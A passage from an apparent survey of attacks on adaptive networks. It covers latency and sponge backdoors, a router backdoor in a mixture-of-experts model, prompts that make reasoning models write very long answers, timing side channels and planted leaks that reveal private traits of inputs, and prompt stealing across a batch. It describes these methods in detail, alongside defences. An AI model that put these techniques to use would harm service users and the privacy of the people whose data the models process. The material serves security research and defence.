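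Networks ran about three to four times as many blocks under EfficFrog as under BadNets. This comparison may exaggerate the slowdown, because a network that BadNets has made confidently wrong can stop sooner than it would on an ordinary image. Poisoning more images raised the number of blocks run on VGG-19 from 3.42 to 4.10, but efficacy stayed at about 0.55, so the benefit to the attacker is unclear.

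The trigger lowered the exits' confidence, as intended. On triggered images, a clean model's highest confidence was mostly between 0.9 and 1.0, while a backdoored model's was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. Designing the trigger pattern carefully helped but wasn't essential. Without this step, VGG-19 ran 3.12 blocks with 5% poisoning.

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the whole training process, as would a company hired to train the model or someone who publishes a pre-trained model for download. Someone who could only insert labelled images into a dataset could not add the second part of the loss, so the attack is harder than the small share of poisoned images suggests.

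### Slowing every input

*Sponge poisoning* needs no trigger. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) describes a way to raise a model's energy use and running time on any input without reducing its accuracy. The attacker needs to control only a few of the model's training updates. A participant in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model by sending updates, could have that much control.

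This attack works on static networks and, like sponge examples, depends on chips that skip multiplications by zero. An attacker could pursue the same goal in a multi-exit network by training the exits to be less confident on all images, but a buyer who knew how much computation the network should save could notice that it saved less in ordinary use.

### What a buyer could detect

Checking accuracy would reveal neither attack. Measuring average speed or energy use could reveal sponge poisoning if the buyer has a clean model or a reliable specification to compare against. However, *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* found that fine-tuning a poisoned model to remove the effect costs more than most users could afford.

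Average speed on ordinary images would not reveal EfficFrog. Chen and colleagues plotted accuracy against computation for these images at 16 exit thresholds, from 0.2 to 0.95, and the curves for clean and backdoored models nearly coincided. By one measure, the distance between the curves was 11–15% of the distance when the images carried the trigger. Two existing defences against ordinary backdoors also failed to stop the attack. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger would probably notice the slowdown only when someone used the trigger and a group of requests all missed the early exits.

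*Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) proposes a backdoor that leaks information rather than slowing the model down. A supplier could train the exits of a multi-exit model so that running time reveals a private property of the input.

A buyer who adds exits to a static model needs to repeat the security tests after the conversion, because testing the original may not be enough either. *Mind Your Heart* (2022) describes a backdoor in the early layers of an ordinary network that stays inactive, even when given the correct trigger, until the buyer converts the network into a multi-exit one. The attack worked on VGG-16, MobileNet and ResNet-56 and evaded several methods for detecting or removing backdoors.

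## When does extra computation become a failure of service?

Doubling a model's work can go unnoticed in one system and make another unusable. The effect depends on how much spare time and capacity the system around the model has, and on whether other users have to wait behind a slow request.

### Deadlines and spare time

In their survey, Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for a system that works through its stages one after another. Suppose the model takes up a fraction $f$ of the system's usual response time $T$, and an attack makes the model $A$ times slower. The whole system then becomes $1 + f(A-1)$ times slower, and it misses a deadline $D$ only if

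$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}$$

For example, a camera system might respond in 40 milliseconds, of which an image classifier takes 20. If the deadline is 60 milliseconds, the attack has to more than double the classifier's running time to make the system miss it. The fully trained SkipNet for ImageNet can use at most about 1.4 times its usual computation, so if running time rose in proportion, the system would still respond in 48 milliseconds. If the deadline were 45 milliseconds, increasing the classifier's running time by any factor above 1.25 would be enough.

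An attack can slow one stage of a system far more than it slows the whole system. SlowTrack, an attack on the camera software of self-driving cars, made the object-tracking stage 454 times slower on average but the whole camera pipeline only 28 times slower. This still caused crashes in about 95% of simulated drives, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. A car that stopped safely whenever its perception fell behind would have fewer collisions, but an attacker could keep it from moving.

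If designers set deadlines by the running time of the full network, including its gates, an attack that restores skipped layers poses little risk, because it can't make the network run more than all of its layers. The risk arises when designers use the average running time to justify a cheaper processor or a tighter deadline.

### Waiting time near full capacity

Shared servers add a second source of delay, because a request may have to wait for others to finish. If a server can process $\mu$ requests per second and is busy a fraction $\rho$ of the time, the average wait before it starts on a new request is

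$$W_q = \frac{\rho}{\mu(1-\rho)}$$

The formula assumes a single server with unlimited waiting room, requests that arrive at random, and processing times that vary in a particular random way. Real systems differ, but their waiting times rise in a similar way as the systems approach full capacity. If each request takes 10 milliseconds on average, increasing the load from 50% to 95% increases the average wait from 10 milliseconds to 190.

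If an attack doubles the work of every request, the load doubles too. The total time per request, including processing, then depends on how busy the server was beforehand:

| Load before | Time per request before | Load after | Time per request after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 ms | 40% | 33 ms |
| 40% | 17 ms | 80% | 100 ms |
| 47.5% | 19 ms | 95% | 400 ms |
| 50% | 20 ms | 100% | grows without limit |

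If only some of the requests are hostile, the load rises less, but everyone in the queue shares the delay.

### DeepSloth when a missed exit means a trip to the cloud

Hong and colleagues tested DeepSloth on MSDNet, a multi-exit network. They split it at the first exit, assuming that a small device would run the first part and a cloud server the rest. The device returns the first exit's prediction if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise, the device sends the input to the server, which adds about 11 milliseconds even when the server is nearby.

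| Dataset | Inputs sent to the cloud, normally | Average latency, normally | Inputs sent under attack | Average latency under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.5 ms | 96% | about 11 ms |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67% | 7.4 ms | 99.97% | about 11 ms |

Latency rose by a factor of about 22 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on Tiny ImageNet. The attack worked almost equally well on both datasets, but before the attack the device had classified nearly all the CIFAR-10 images by itself and only a third of the Tiny ImageNet images. The average latencies match the share of inputs sent over the network multiplied by 11 milliseconds, so they seem to include only the network delay.

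The summary of this work gives a different figure for such a deployment, in which the attack "amplifies the latency by 1.5–5×." According to the detailed account of the experiment, this is the ratio of the latency added for the victim to the time the attacker spends on each perturbation, not the victim's slowdown. Each perturbation takes about 2 milliseconds on a V100 graphics processor. The attack adds about 10.5 milliseconds on CIFAR-10, roughly five times as long, and 3.6 milliseconds on Tiny ImageNet, a little under twice as long.

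That ratio helps show whether an attack is worth the effort, but it compares computing time on an expensive processor with time spent waiting for a network. Even under attack, the system was no slower than one that sends every image to the cloud. Hong and colleagues considered each image separately, so their test does not show what happens when the extra images reach a server that other people are using.

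### GateDrain and a shared cloud server

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, added the shared queue. In their system, a small image classifier on an edge device answers when its top probability exceeds the second by at least 0.72, and sends the image to a larger classifier in the cloud when the gap is smaller. The gate chooses between two separate models, but an attacker can manipulate it in the same way as an early exit. If $m(x')$ is the gap for the altered image $x'$, the attack minimises

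$$\max\big(m(x') - 0.72 + 0.02,\; 0\big)$$

which reaches zero once the gap is safely below the threshold. With changes of at most 8/255 to any pixel value, the share of CIFAR-100 images sent to the cloud rose from 46.3% to 99.9%, or 2.16 times the usual demand.

Weaker attackers also raised the share of images sent to the cloud. Perturbations made on a substitute model raised it to 69%. Random changes, selected by observing only whether the image went to the cloud, raised it to 89% with at most 31 observations per image. An attacker who can choose the picture needs no perturbation, because nearly half of ordinary images go to the cloud anyway. One who could check eight ordinary images and submit one that the gate sends to the cloud would succeed more than 99% of the time.

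To measure the effect on other users, Gu and colleagues simulated a queue using processing times from an A100 graphics processor. Fifty clients each send one image per second on average. The cloud model processes one image at a time, in 27.4 milliseconds, so it can handle about 36.5 per second. Normally about 23 images per second reach it, or 63% of its capacity.

If a fraction $\varphi$ of the traffic is hostile, the number of images reaching the cloud each second is

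$$\lambda_c = \Lambda\,\big[(1-\varphi)\,q_b + \varphi\,q_a\big]$$

where $\Lambda$ is the total number of images sent per second, and $q_b$ and $q_a$ are the shares of ordinary and hostile images that the gate sends on. Setting this equal to the capacity $\mu$ gives the hostile share that uses up all of it:

$$\varphi^* = \frac{\mu/\Lambda - q_b}{q_a - q_b} = \frac{36.5/50 - 0.46}{1 - 0.46} \approx 0.50$$

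Whether extra computation causes a failure of service depends heavily on spare capacity. If the server could process only 25 images per second, it would normally run at 92% load, and about 7% hostile traffic would be enough to overload it. If it could process all 50, manipulating the gate could not overload it.

When half the traffic was hostile, the 99th-percentile delay for other users' images in the cloud rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds, a factor of 10.46, so one in a hundred of those images took longer than 1.7 seconds. The delay could hardly go higher, because the simulated server had room for only 64 images, which took about 1,750 milliseconds to process one after another, and it rejected new images when full. When 40% of the traffic was hostile, the server was at 93% load and the 99th-percentile delay was about 0.8 seconds.

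The factor of 10.46 applies to one pattern of arrivals. With three other patterns, the delay under attack was almost the same, between 1.64 and 1.71 seconds, but the normal delay varied from 0.133 to 0.757 seconds. The factor therefore ranged from 2.3 to 12.8. It was lowest when all clients sent their images at the same moment, which caused long queues even without an attack.

An attacker who controls half of a service's traffic could create the same demand in the cloud more simply, by having the 25 hostile clients send a little over twice as many ordinary images. Altering the images matters mainly when the service limits how many requests each client can send. Limiting how many images each client can send to the cloud addresses the problem more directly, and *GateDrain* tests several such limits.

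### One slow token in a batch

Batching can also make one user's request delay another's. An ordinary batch in a looped language model waits for its slowest token. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* measured this effect on ordinary text, but a hostile text that made the model run every loop could slow all the others in its batch.

No published study appears to have tested this as an attack, so it remains an inference from how batching works. If it worked, it would need little hostile traffic. When a server fills batches of 32 at random and a fraction $p$ of requests is hostile, the probability that a batch contains at least one hostile request is $1 - (1-p)^{32}$, which is 48% for $p = 0.02$ and 97% for $p = 0.10$.

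The attack may be harder than this calculation suggests. The attacker writes the prompt, but the model generates the tokens that follow, and nearly all of those would have to run every loop for the attack to work. A server that uses continuous depth batching would also avoid most of the wait, because it replaces finished tokens between loops.

Language models with early exits have the same problem. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) reports that simple batching rarely lets a whole batch exit early, so the model runs at close to the speed of one without exits. An attacker then has little saving left to remove. One remedy it describes is to pause the texts whose tokens need the deep layers, continue with the others, and run the deep layers for all the paused texts together every few steps. Easy texts then don't wait for hard ones, but an attacker could again reduce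 the saving by making more tokens need the deep layers.

### Overloading one device while others idle

Large models with expert routing often spread their experts over several graphics processors. Each layer finishes only when the busiest processor does, so uneven routing slows the model without adding arithmetic.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepetitionCurse*, caused this imbalance with prompts that repeat a single token. The repeated tokens have nearly identical internal data, so the router sends them all to the same few experts. If each token uses $k$ experts, and the model runs on $M$ processors with $E_d$ experts each, the busiest processor can receive at most

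$$\frac{\min(k, E_d)}{k/M}$$

times its fair share of the work. Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. On eight processors with one expert each, the limit is 1/(2/8) = 4, because the two chosen experts have to be on different processors. On two processors with four experts each, the limit is 2 if both experts are on the same processor. If they are on different ones, the load stays even and the attack has no effect in that layer.

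On eight processors, batches containing only attack prompts took 20% to 148% longer to produce their first token, depending on the model. When half the prompts in a batch were attacks, the increase was 7% to 65%. Models with many small experts slowed down less on eight processors but became more vulnerable when spread across more. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B took 22% longer on eight processors and 115% longer on 32.

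The attacker can't choose which experts will receive the repeated token, and usually doesn't know which processors hold them. An operator can therefore place the experts that receive repeated tokens on different processors. In a simulation of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 16 processors, this reduced Huang and colleagues' measure of concentration by 37%. Separating experts doesn't help a model such as Llama-4-Scout, which sends each token to only one routed expert.

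An attacker who supplies the model can choose which experts it uses. In *Trigger the Straggler*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor called Load Hijack by changing only the router's weights. When a secret phrase comes before the text, the router sends 92% to 96% of the expert assignments to experts on one processor. When they trained the router only to respond to the phrase, it sent all text to those experts, so they had to add training stages that restored ordinary routing for text without the phrase.

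On a Mixtral model running on four processors, the target processor received an estimated 49 times as much expert work as the comparison processor. The 99th-percentile time to the first token rose by only 43%, and throughput fell by 14%. As in the deadline formula, expert calculations are only part of the running time, so the slowdown was much smaller than the imbalance.

The attack also requires the supplier to know in advance which experts will share a processor, and it fails if the operator moves them. Even without the phrase, the attack made the Mixtral model worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its perplexity from 9.1 to 12.2. A careful buyer could notice this, although the model's scores on two reasoning tests hardly changed.

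### Attacks that lengthen the answer

Attacks on gates can add back only the computation the gates had saved. An attacker can add more computation to a reasoning model, which writes out its working before answering, because each additional token requires another run of the model. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short puzzles that lead reasoning models to produce very long responses. On Qwen3-32B, responses to one set of these puzzles averaged 19,698 tokens, compared with 1,394 for simple factual questions.

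They then simulated a server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. With one request in ten hostile, the effect depended on the longest answer the server allowed:

| Limit on answer length (tokens) | Ordinary requests per minute, no attack | With 10% hostile requests | Computing time used by hostile requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 9.65 | 6.90 | 27% |
| 8K | 8.69 | 5.73 | 43% |
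| 16K | 7.89 | 4.36 | 57% |
| 32K | 8.52 | 4.28 | 64% |

At the highest limit, each hostile request used about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary one. If an attack on a gate doubled the work of each hostile request, the same 10% of traffic would use only about 18% of the computing time. In a looped model, the two effects would multiply because a longer answer has more tokens and each token could run more loops.

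The simulation probably overstates the difference for services that handle difficult questions, because all its ordinary requests were simple factual questions. The puzzles' answers were only about 1.6 times as long as Qwen3-32B's answers to competition mathematics problems, which averaged 12,662 tokens.

Handling one request at a time also exaggerates the delay for other users. Many current servers use continuous batching, which starts a new request when one finishes, while longer ones continue. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a different attack that lengthens answers on such a server. Even when 50% to 75% of requests were hostile, other users waited only 3% to 6% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer. The operator still pays for the long answers, but other users hardly notice them while the server has memory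 to spare.

Memory is the weak point, because the server stores keys and values for every token of every unfinished text. Once memory is full, the next request has to wait. If the server handles requests strictly in order of arrival, smaller requests behind it also wait, even if they would fit. The server may also interrupt a text, discard its keys and values, and recompute them later. Wang and colleagues kept memory nearly full and made other users wait up to 742 times as long for their first token, at 30% to 40% lower cost than existing attacks.

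## What does a network's running time reveal about its input?

When a network stops early on some inputs but not others, its running time carries information about the input. A side channel is a by-product of a computation, such as its power use or running time, from which an observer can learn something secret. A side channel based on running time is called a timing channel. Encryption doesn't close a timing channel, because it hides the contents of messages but not when they are sent.

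A web service might use a network with three exits to classify photographs of skin moles as benign or malignant. If photographs of benign moles usually leave at the first exit and those of malignant moles usually go further, someone watching the encrypted traffic can make an informed guess at the diagnosis from the time between upload and reply.

### How one timing changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For malignant moles $M$, benign moles $B$ and an observed time $t$,

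$$\frac{P(M \mid t)}{P(B \mid t)} = \frac{P(t \mid M)}{P(t \mid B)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of the uploaded moles are malignant, and that 80% of benign moles and 30% of malignant ones leave at the first exit. Without timing information, the odds of malignancy are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A slow reply means that the image continued past the first exit, as 70% of malignant moles and 20% of benign ones do. This multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, which raises them to 0.875, a probability of 47%. A fast reply multiplies the original odds by 0.3/0.8, which lowers the probability from 20% to 9%.

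On a static network, both kinds of mole take the same time, so the factor is 1 and the timing changes nothing.

### An attack on six adaptive networks

Akinsanya and Brennan (2024), in *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, tested this on real networks. Their attacker is an ordinary customer of the service who doesn't know the model's design or weights and proceeds in three steps:

1. The attacker sends the service images whose labels they already know and records how long each reply takes.
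2. They train a small neural network to predict the label from the time alone.
3. When a victim sends an image, the attacker times the encrypted reply and gives that time to the small network.

Akinsanya and Brennan attacked SkipNet, BlockDrop and four networks with early exits: Branchy-AlexNet, Shallow-Deep Networks, MSDNet and RANet. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of skin moles and a set of faces in three age groups. They also sorted the response times into clusters, since some times may give away much more than others. These are some of their results on a local network:

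| Network | Images | Chance | Correct guesses, all images | Correct guesses, most revealing cluster | Share of images in that cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANet | Moles | 50% | 72% | 95% | 23% |
| Branchy-AlexNet | Moles | 50% | 70% | 83% | 27% |
| SkipNet | Moles | 50% | 55% | 77% | 10% |
| Shallow-Deep | Faces | 33% | 43% | 94% | 5% |
| BlockDrop | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 26% | 99% | 5% |
| SkipNet | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 18% | 61% | 2% |

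Akinsanya and Brennan's headline result is that timing can make a correct guess up to 9.89 times as likely. That figure is for the BlockDrop cluster in the table, where the attacker was right 98.94% of the time instead of 10%, but the cluster holds fewer than 5% of the images. Over all CIFAR-10 images, timing made correct guesses about 2.6 times as likely.

Static networks leaked least. For AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-110, the attacker guessed moles correctly 47–50% of the time and age groups 32–35% of the time, no better than chance. Among the adaptive networks, SkipNet leaked least on moles and faces, while RANet leaked least on CIFAR-10, where the attacker was right 12% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the attacker had to name one of 20 broader categories and was right at most 7.3% of the time for any network, compared with 5% by chance.

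Half the moles in this test were malignant, which makes the leak look more useful than it might be in a clinic. In Branchy-AlexNet's fastest cluster, 83% of the moles were benign. If only 5% of uploaded moles were malignant and the timings stayed the same, the probability of malignancy, by Bayes' rule, would be about 1% after a fast reply and 8% after any slower one. The attacker would learn something about each patient but could rarely name the diagnosis with confidence.

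### Why easy classes give themselves away

Running time leaks information about an input's class when one class is easier than another for the early layers. All four networks with early exits recognised benign moles sooner than malignant ones, and people under 20 or over 50 sooner than those in between. An attacker could therefore guess which classes would finish sooner without knowing which of these networks the service used. The easy CIFAR-10 classes were different for BlockDrop and SkipNet.

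Changing the exit threshold affects how the leak is spread across images more than its overall size. When Akinsanya and Brennan made Branchy-AlexNet's first exit stricter, the attacker's success on the fastest cluster of faces rose from 78% to 100%, but the cluster shrank from 4.2% of the images to 0.7%. With looser thresholds, the attacker's success was at most 47% in any cluster. But over all images, the attacker was right 43%, 46% and 41% of the time under the strict, middle and loose settings.

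Deeper networks that skip blocks leaked more about their inputs. BlockDrop used 469 different patterns of blocks on CIFAR-10 when it had 54 blocks to choose from, but only 53 patterns when it had 15. The attacker's overall success rate was 26% with the deeper network and 11% with the shallower one.

Timing can also help show whether someone has tampered with an image. The attacker could tell ordinary CIFAR-10 images from ones altered to cause a wrong answer 63% of the time on BlockDrop and 57% on SkipNet, compared with 50% by guessing.

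### Over the public internet

Akinsanya and Brennan then imagined two companies, one that checks skin moles and one that estimates job applicants' ages. They ran the companies' models on a Google Cloud server in South Carolina and timed the replies from New Jersey, about 700 miles away. A round trip took about 13 milliseconds and varied by about 1 millisecond.

The attack on RANet's mole predictions lost little accuracy. The attacker was right on 69% of all images and on 86% of those in the most revealing cluster, which held 23% of the images. Against BlockDrop on CIFAR-10, the attacker's accuracy fell from 99% to 76% in the most revealing cluster and from 26% to 17% overall.

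These results depend on conditions that many services don't meet:

- The attacker and the victim are on the same network in the same place, so that the attacker can see the victim's traffic.
- The attacker knows when the victim sends an image to the model.
- The attacker can send any number of queries without raising suspicion, and has images much like the victim's.
- The server processes each query alone, not in batches.

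The timing profiles also averaged five measurements per image on the local network and ten over the internet. A victim would normally send an image once, and a single timing is noisier.

Batching could weaken the timing channel considerably. If large batches wait for their slowest input, almost every customer would see the same response time, but early exits would save very little. A scheduler that releases each input as soon as it finishes, as continuous depth batching does for the tokens of looped models, would restore the savings but probably also the timing leak.

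### Leaks that someone plants in training

The networks in those tests leaked information by accident, but a supplier can make the leak stronger and choose what it reveals. *Weaponizing the Exit* considers a cloud company that provides both the model and the server. The model runs in a hardware-isolated part of the processor, so the company can't read customers' images, but it can still time each query.

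It picks a trait, such as whether a face belongs to a child, and assigns it an exit $T$. Training then makes the network confident at $T$ on images with the trait and uncertain at $T$ on the rest. At earlier exits it does the reverse, so that images with the trait don't leave too soon. One part of the training loss is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(H(f_T(x)),\, z\big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction at exit $T$, and $z$ is 1 for images with the trait and 0 for others. Lowering this covariance ties low entropy, and so an early stop, to the trait.

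*Weaponizing the Exit* reports tests on ten traits with VGG-16. On average, 79% of the images that left at the chosen exit had the trait, and 71% of the images with the trait left there. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.73, compared with 0.25 for the best method of guessing the trait from a normally trained network's exits. Accuracy on the main task fell by no more than 1.3 percentage points and sometimes rose. The company could identify the exit from the running time more than 99% of the time, because it measures on its own server, where there is no internet delay.

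The attack was weakest when recognising the trait was harder than the model's own task. One network separates benign from malignant breast tissue, and the chosen traits were particular types of benign tumour. In at least one test, fewer than half of the images at the chosen exit showed the chosen type.

An attacker may need to control only part of the training. *FedLeaks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2026) shows that one dishonest participant in federated learning, where several parties train a model together, can deliberately create a timing channel and exploit it after the model goes into service. In experiments with three datasets and three kinds of adaptive network, these channels were much stronger than those left by honest training. Mitigations that had worked against accidental leaks no longer gave adequate protection, and applying them reduced accuracy or efficiency so much that the model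 became impractical without extensive retraining.

### Padding every answer to the same time

The obvious way to hide the running time is to hold each answer until the slowest possible input would have finished. Someone watching the network traffic then sees the same delay every time, regardless of which exit the model used or who trained it.

The cost is the faster response for which many operators adopt early exits. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 60% of inputs finish in 2 milliseconds, 25% in 5 and 15% in 10. An operator could also compromise by releasing answers at only two times:

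| When the server replies | Average response time | Most that a timing reveals, on average |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as it finishes | 3.95 ms | 1.35 bits |
| After 5 or 10 ms | 5.75 ms | 0.61 bits |
| Always after 10 ms | 10 ms | 0 bits |

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The last column gives the entropy of the response times, which limits how much they can reveal on average about any trait of the input. A rare response time can still reveal a great deal about the few inputs that produce it.

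A server can pad its response times and still save computation. It can finish an easy image in 2 milliseconds, hold the answer until the release time, and work on another request in the meantime. The customer loses the faster reply, but the operator keeps the savings in energy and capacity. Those savings disappear if the server fills the time by running the remaining layers.

*FedLeaks* matters mainly for defences that hide only some of the variation in running time. When only a few patterns of computation leak information, an operator might equalise or remove them and keep most of the computational saving. If an attacker has tied exit times closely to a trait of the input, the operator can safely keep less of that saving. Padding every response to the maximum running time still works against someone watching network traffic, but the model then responds no faster than a static one.

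Another option is to change when the network exits. *Prediction Privacy in Distributed Multi-Exit Neural Networks* (Kannan, Feamster and Hoffmann, 2023) studies networks split between small sensors and a more powerful machine. An eavesdropper may work out the prediction from which exit the network takes. One policy in the paper chooses the exit partly at random. This hides the prediction about as well as a completely random choice does, with more accurate answers and little overhead. A policy that protects the predicted label may still expose other traits of the input, such as the age of the person in a photograph.

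### When both paths take the same time

Padding equalises the total time, but the computation may leave other traces on the machine. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found one in AMX, a matrix-multiplication unit in the cores of Intel's recent server processors. To save power, AMX shuts down in stages when idle. A multiplication takes about 50 processor cycles if the unit is fully powered and up to 20,000 if it has to wake from the deepest shutdown stage.

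After an early exit, the AMX unit sits idle while the padding runs, and it starts to power down. An attacker whose program shares a core with the model can detect this by timing one AMX multiplication of their own, which runs slower if the model hasn't used the unit recently.

Kalyanapu and colleagues tested this on a six-layer network for handwritten digits, with an exit after the second layer. The early and full paths took essentially the same time, so the total running time didn't reveal which path an input had taken. The attack still identified the path correctly in 99.72% of 20,000 trials. It worked less well when the exit skipped fewer layers, because the unit had less time to cool down.

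The attack also identified which of two experts a language model had used, with 100% accuracy when one expert had at least eight more layers than the other. Accuracy fell to 82% with a difference of four layers, and with a difference of two the attack did no better than guessing. The two experts differed in depth by design, so this result doesn't apply to models whose experts are all the same size.

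The exit an input takes can also help reveal whether the input was in the training set, because models tend to be more confident on examples they saw in training. *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (2022) reports that existing attacks that try to identify training examples are less effective on multi-exit networks than on ordinary ones, but that information about the exits strengthens these attacks. It also presents a defence, TimeGuard, that stopped the strengthened attacks. GateBleed used only AMX timings to guess whether an example was in the training set, and was right 81% of the time on a language model with an early exit.

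In that test the attacker sent the query, so no other customer's input could leak. To spy on someone else, an attacker would have to share a processor core with the model at the right moment. The attack also doesn't apply to models that run on graphics processors, which don't contain AMX.

In a later article on the same attack, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues explain that the usual padding instructions do nothing, so they don't keep AMX powered up. Padding with real matrix multiplications could, but it would use the energy the exit was meant to save. For a model that normally runs 2 of its 16 experts, running all 16 every time would take up to eight times as long.

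Fixing the power-saving adds less overhead. Keeping the AMX unit fully powered all the time raises power use by up to 12%, and keeping it in its deepest power-saving stage between multiplications lengthens running time by about 35%. The operating system can also reset the unit whenever the core switches between programs, which adds less than 2% to running time if switches are rare but as much as 30% at a thousand switches per second. Lenovo released a firmware update in 2024 that removes the deepest stages. According to the later article, attacks from the same machine still work after the update.

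### Leaks between users in one batch

Expert routing can expose another user's text even without timing measurements. In some designs, each expert processes a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. Tokens from different users compete for these places, so one user's text can affect another's answer.

In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) used the competition between tokens for places in an expert to read a victim's message one character at a time. The attacker fills an expert until one place is left, then submits a guess at the next character. If the guess is right, the guessed token and the victim's token have identical scores, and whichever comes first in the batch gets the place. The attacker sends the batch twice, reversing the order the second time, and checks whether the expert processed the guessed token only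 when it came first.

The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words in full, using about 100 queries per character. However, the attacker needed the model's weights, control over the batch order, and a way to have the victim's message processed repeatedly. Yona and colleagues also made the task easier by using only the first two blocks of a Mixtral model, changing its routing to the vulnerable kind, rounding the router's weights to produce ties, and limiting guesses to lowercase letters and spaces. Padding the response time would not help, because the leak is in the model's output. Giving each user's tokens a separate allowance of places would remove the competition the attack relies on.

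## Do accuracy and safety behaviour depend on how many layers run?

A gated network is in effect a set of networks that share weights. A network with seven exits contains seven classifiers of different depths, and a looped model with a limit of four loops contains four language models. A network with skip gates contains a different network for each pattern of open and closed gates. Testing one of these networks may provide little evidence about the others.

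*NEO-KD* (2023), which proposes a way to make multi-exit networks more resistant to attack, reports an experiment in which perturbations designed to fool one exit often failed against others. It used a seven-exit network for CIFAR-100 after adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images as well as ordinary ones. Perturbations aimed at the first exit fooled it on 82% of images, the second exit on 29% and the seventh on 13%. Perturbations aimed at the seventh exit fooled it on 80% of images and the first exit on 16%.

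No depth was consistently the most robust. Under the same kind of attack, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 28% at the first exit to 25% at the last, while accuracy on ImageNet rose from 26% to 32%.

### A gradient for a path the image no longer takes

To lower a network's accuracy, an attacker changes the image by following the gradient of the network's error. In a gated network, that change can also flip a gate, so the altered image takes a different path from the one used to compute the gradient. Tao, Duan and colleagues call this the lagged gradient in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* (2022).

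Suppose a block is closed, and brightening a pixel lowers the score of the correct class by 0.1 on the current path. If the brighter pixel also opens the gate, and the block adds 0.4 to that score, the score rises by 0.3, which is the opposite of what the attacker intended.

For a SkipNet block, the full gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla x_{i+1} = g_i\,\nabla B_i + (1-g_i)\,\nabla x_i + (B_i - x_i)\,\nabla g_i$$

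An ordinary attack treats the gate $g_i$ as a constant and so leaves out the last term. Tao and colleagues keep it, replacing the hard gate with the smooth function $\sigma(\lambda q_i)$, where $q_i$ is the gate's raw score and $\lambda$ sets how steeply the function rises. These are the accuracies on ImageNet after an attack that changes the image in a single step:

| Largest change to a pixel value (levels out of 255) | SkipNet, ordinary attack | SkipNet, gate-aware attack | Static 101-layer network, ordinary attack |
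|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.0% | 77.0% | 77.3% |
| 1 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 6.8% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 11.6% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| 8 | 15.3% | 5.3% | 12.9% |

With a limit of 8 levels, SkipNet appears more robust than the static network under the ordinary attack but less robust under the gate-aware attack. Yet the attacks flipped only about 8% of the gates, or two or three of SkipNet's 32.

The difference nearly disappears when the attacker takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time. With 100 steps, both attacks fooled SkipNet on every CIFAR-10 image. Tao and colleagues then made the task harder by allowing changes to only 5% of the pixels. Under that limit, one standard method succeeded on 51.2% of images without the extra term and 52.2% with it, compared with 48.8% for the static network. Weak tests can therefore make a gated network look safer than it is, but a strong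 gradient attack estimates its robustness almost correctly even if it ignores the gates.

Tao and colleagues found that a small $\lambda$ worked best for large single steps. A very small $\lambda$ keeps every smooth gate close to 0.5, so the attack may succeed by averaging over many paths rather than by predicting which gates will flip.

Tests designed for static networks can also mislead. *NEO-KD* reports that when attacks aimed to fool all seven exits of the CIFAR-100 network, average accuracy was 38% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, but only 18% under 100 steps of a simple gradient attack. AutoAttack is usually the harder of the two to withstand.

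### Do early exits make a classifier more robust?

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Triple Wins*, argued that early exits can improve accuracy, robustness and efficiency together. They added six exits to a 38-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and gave it adversarial training. They then tested it with nine attacks: one aimed at each of the seven exits, one that raised the average error over all exits, and one that chose whichever single-exit perturbation raised that average most. The table gives the accuracy under the most damaging attack, with changes of up to 8/255:

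| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Multiplications per image (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 83.6% | 42.3% | 79 |
| Static, compressed | 83.8% | 43.0% | 57 |
| Seven exits, trained against attacks on the last exit only | 83.7% | 5.6% | 48 |
| Seven exits, trained against attacks on all exits | 83.8% | 43.3% | 58 |

The fully trained network was one percentage point more robust than the static one and used 27% less computation. On a second design, MobileNetV2, the gain was less than 0.1 points. The results support the claim that a network with exits can be as robust as a static one with less computation, but a compressed static network did almost as well. Adversarial training also removed much of the saving, since the same network saved 63% without it.

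Testing a network at only one depth can miss a weakness at another. The network trained only at its last exit scored 42.7% when the attack targeted that exit, slightly better than the static network, but 5.6% when the attack targeted the second exit.

Haque and Yang (2023), in *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, also concluded that early-exit networks are more robust than static ones. They tested perturbations made on a substitute model, using VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet. Perturbations made on static networks fooled early-exit networks less often than perturbations made on early-exit networks fooled static ones. But this comparison changes both the substitute and the target. Haque and Yang also report that early-exit networks make better substitutes, which may explain the result. A fairer test would apply the same perturbations to the static and early-exit versions of one network.

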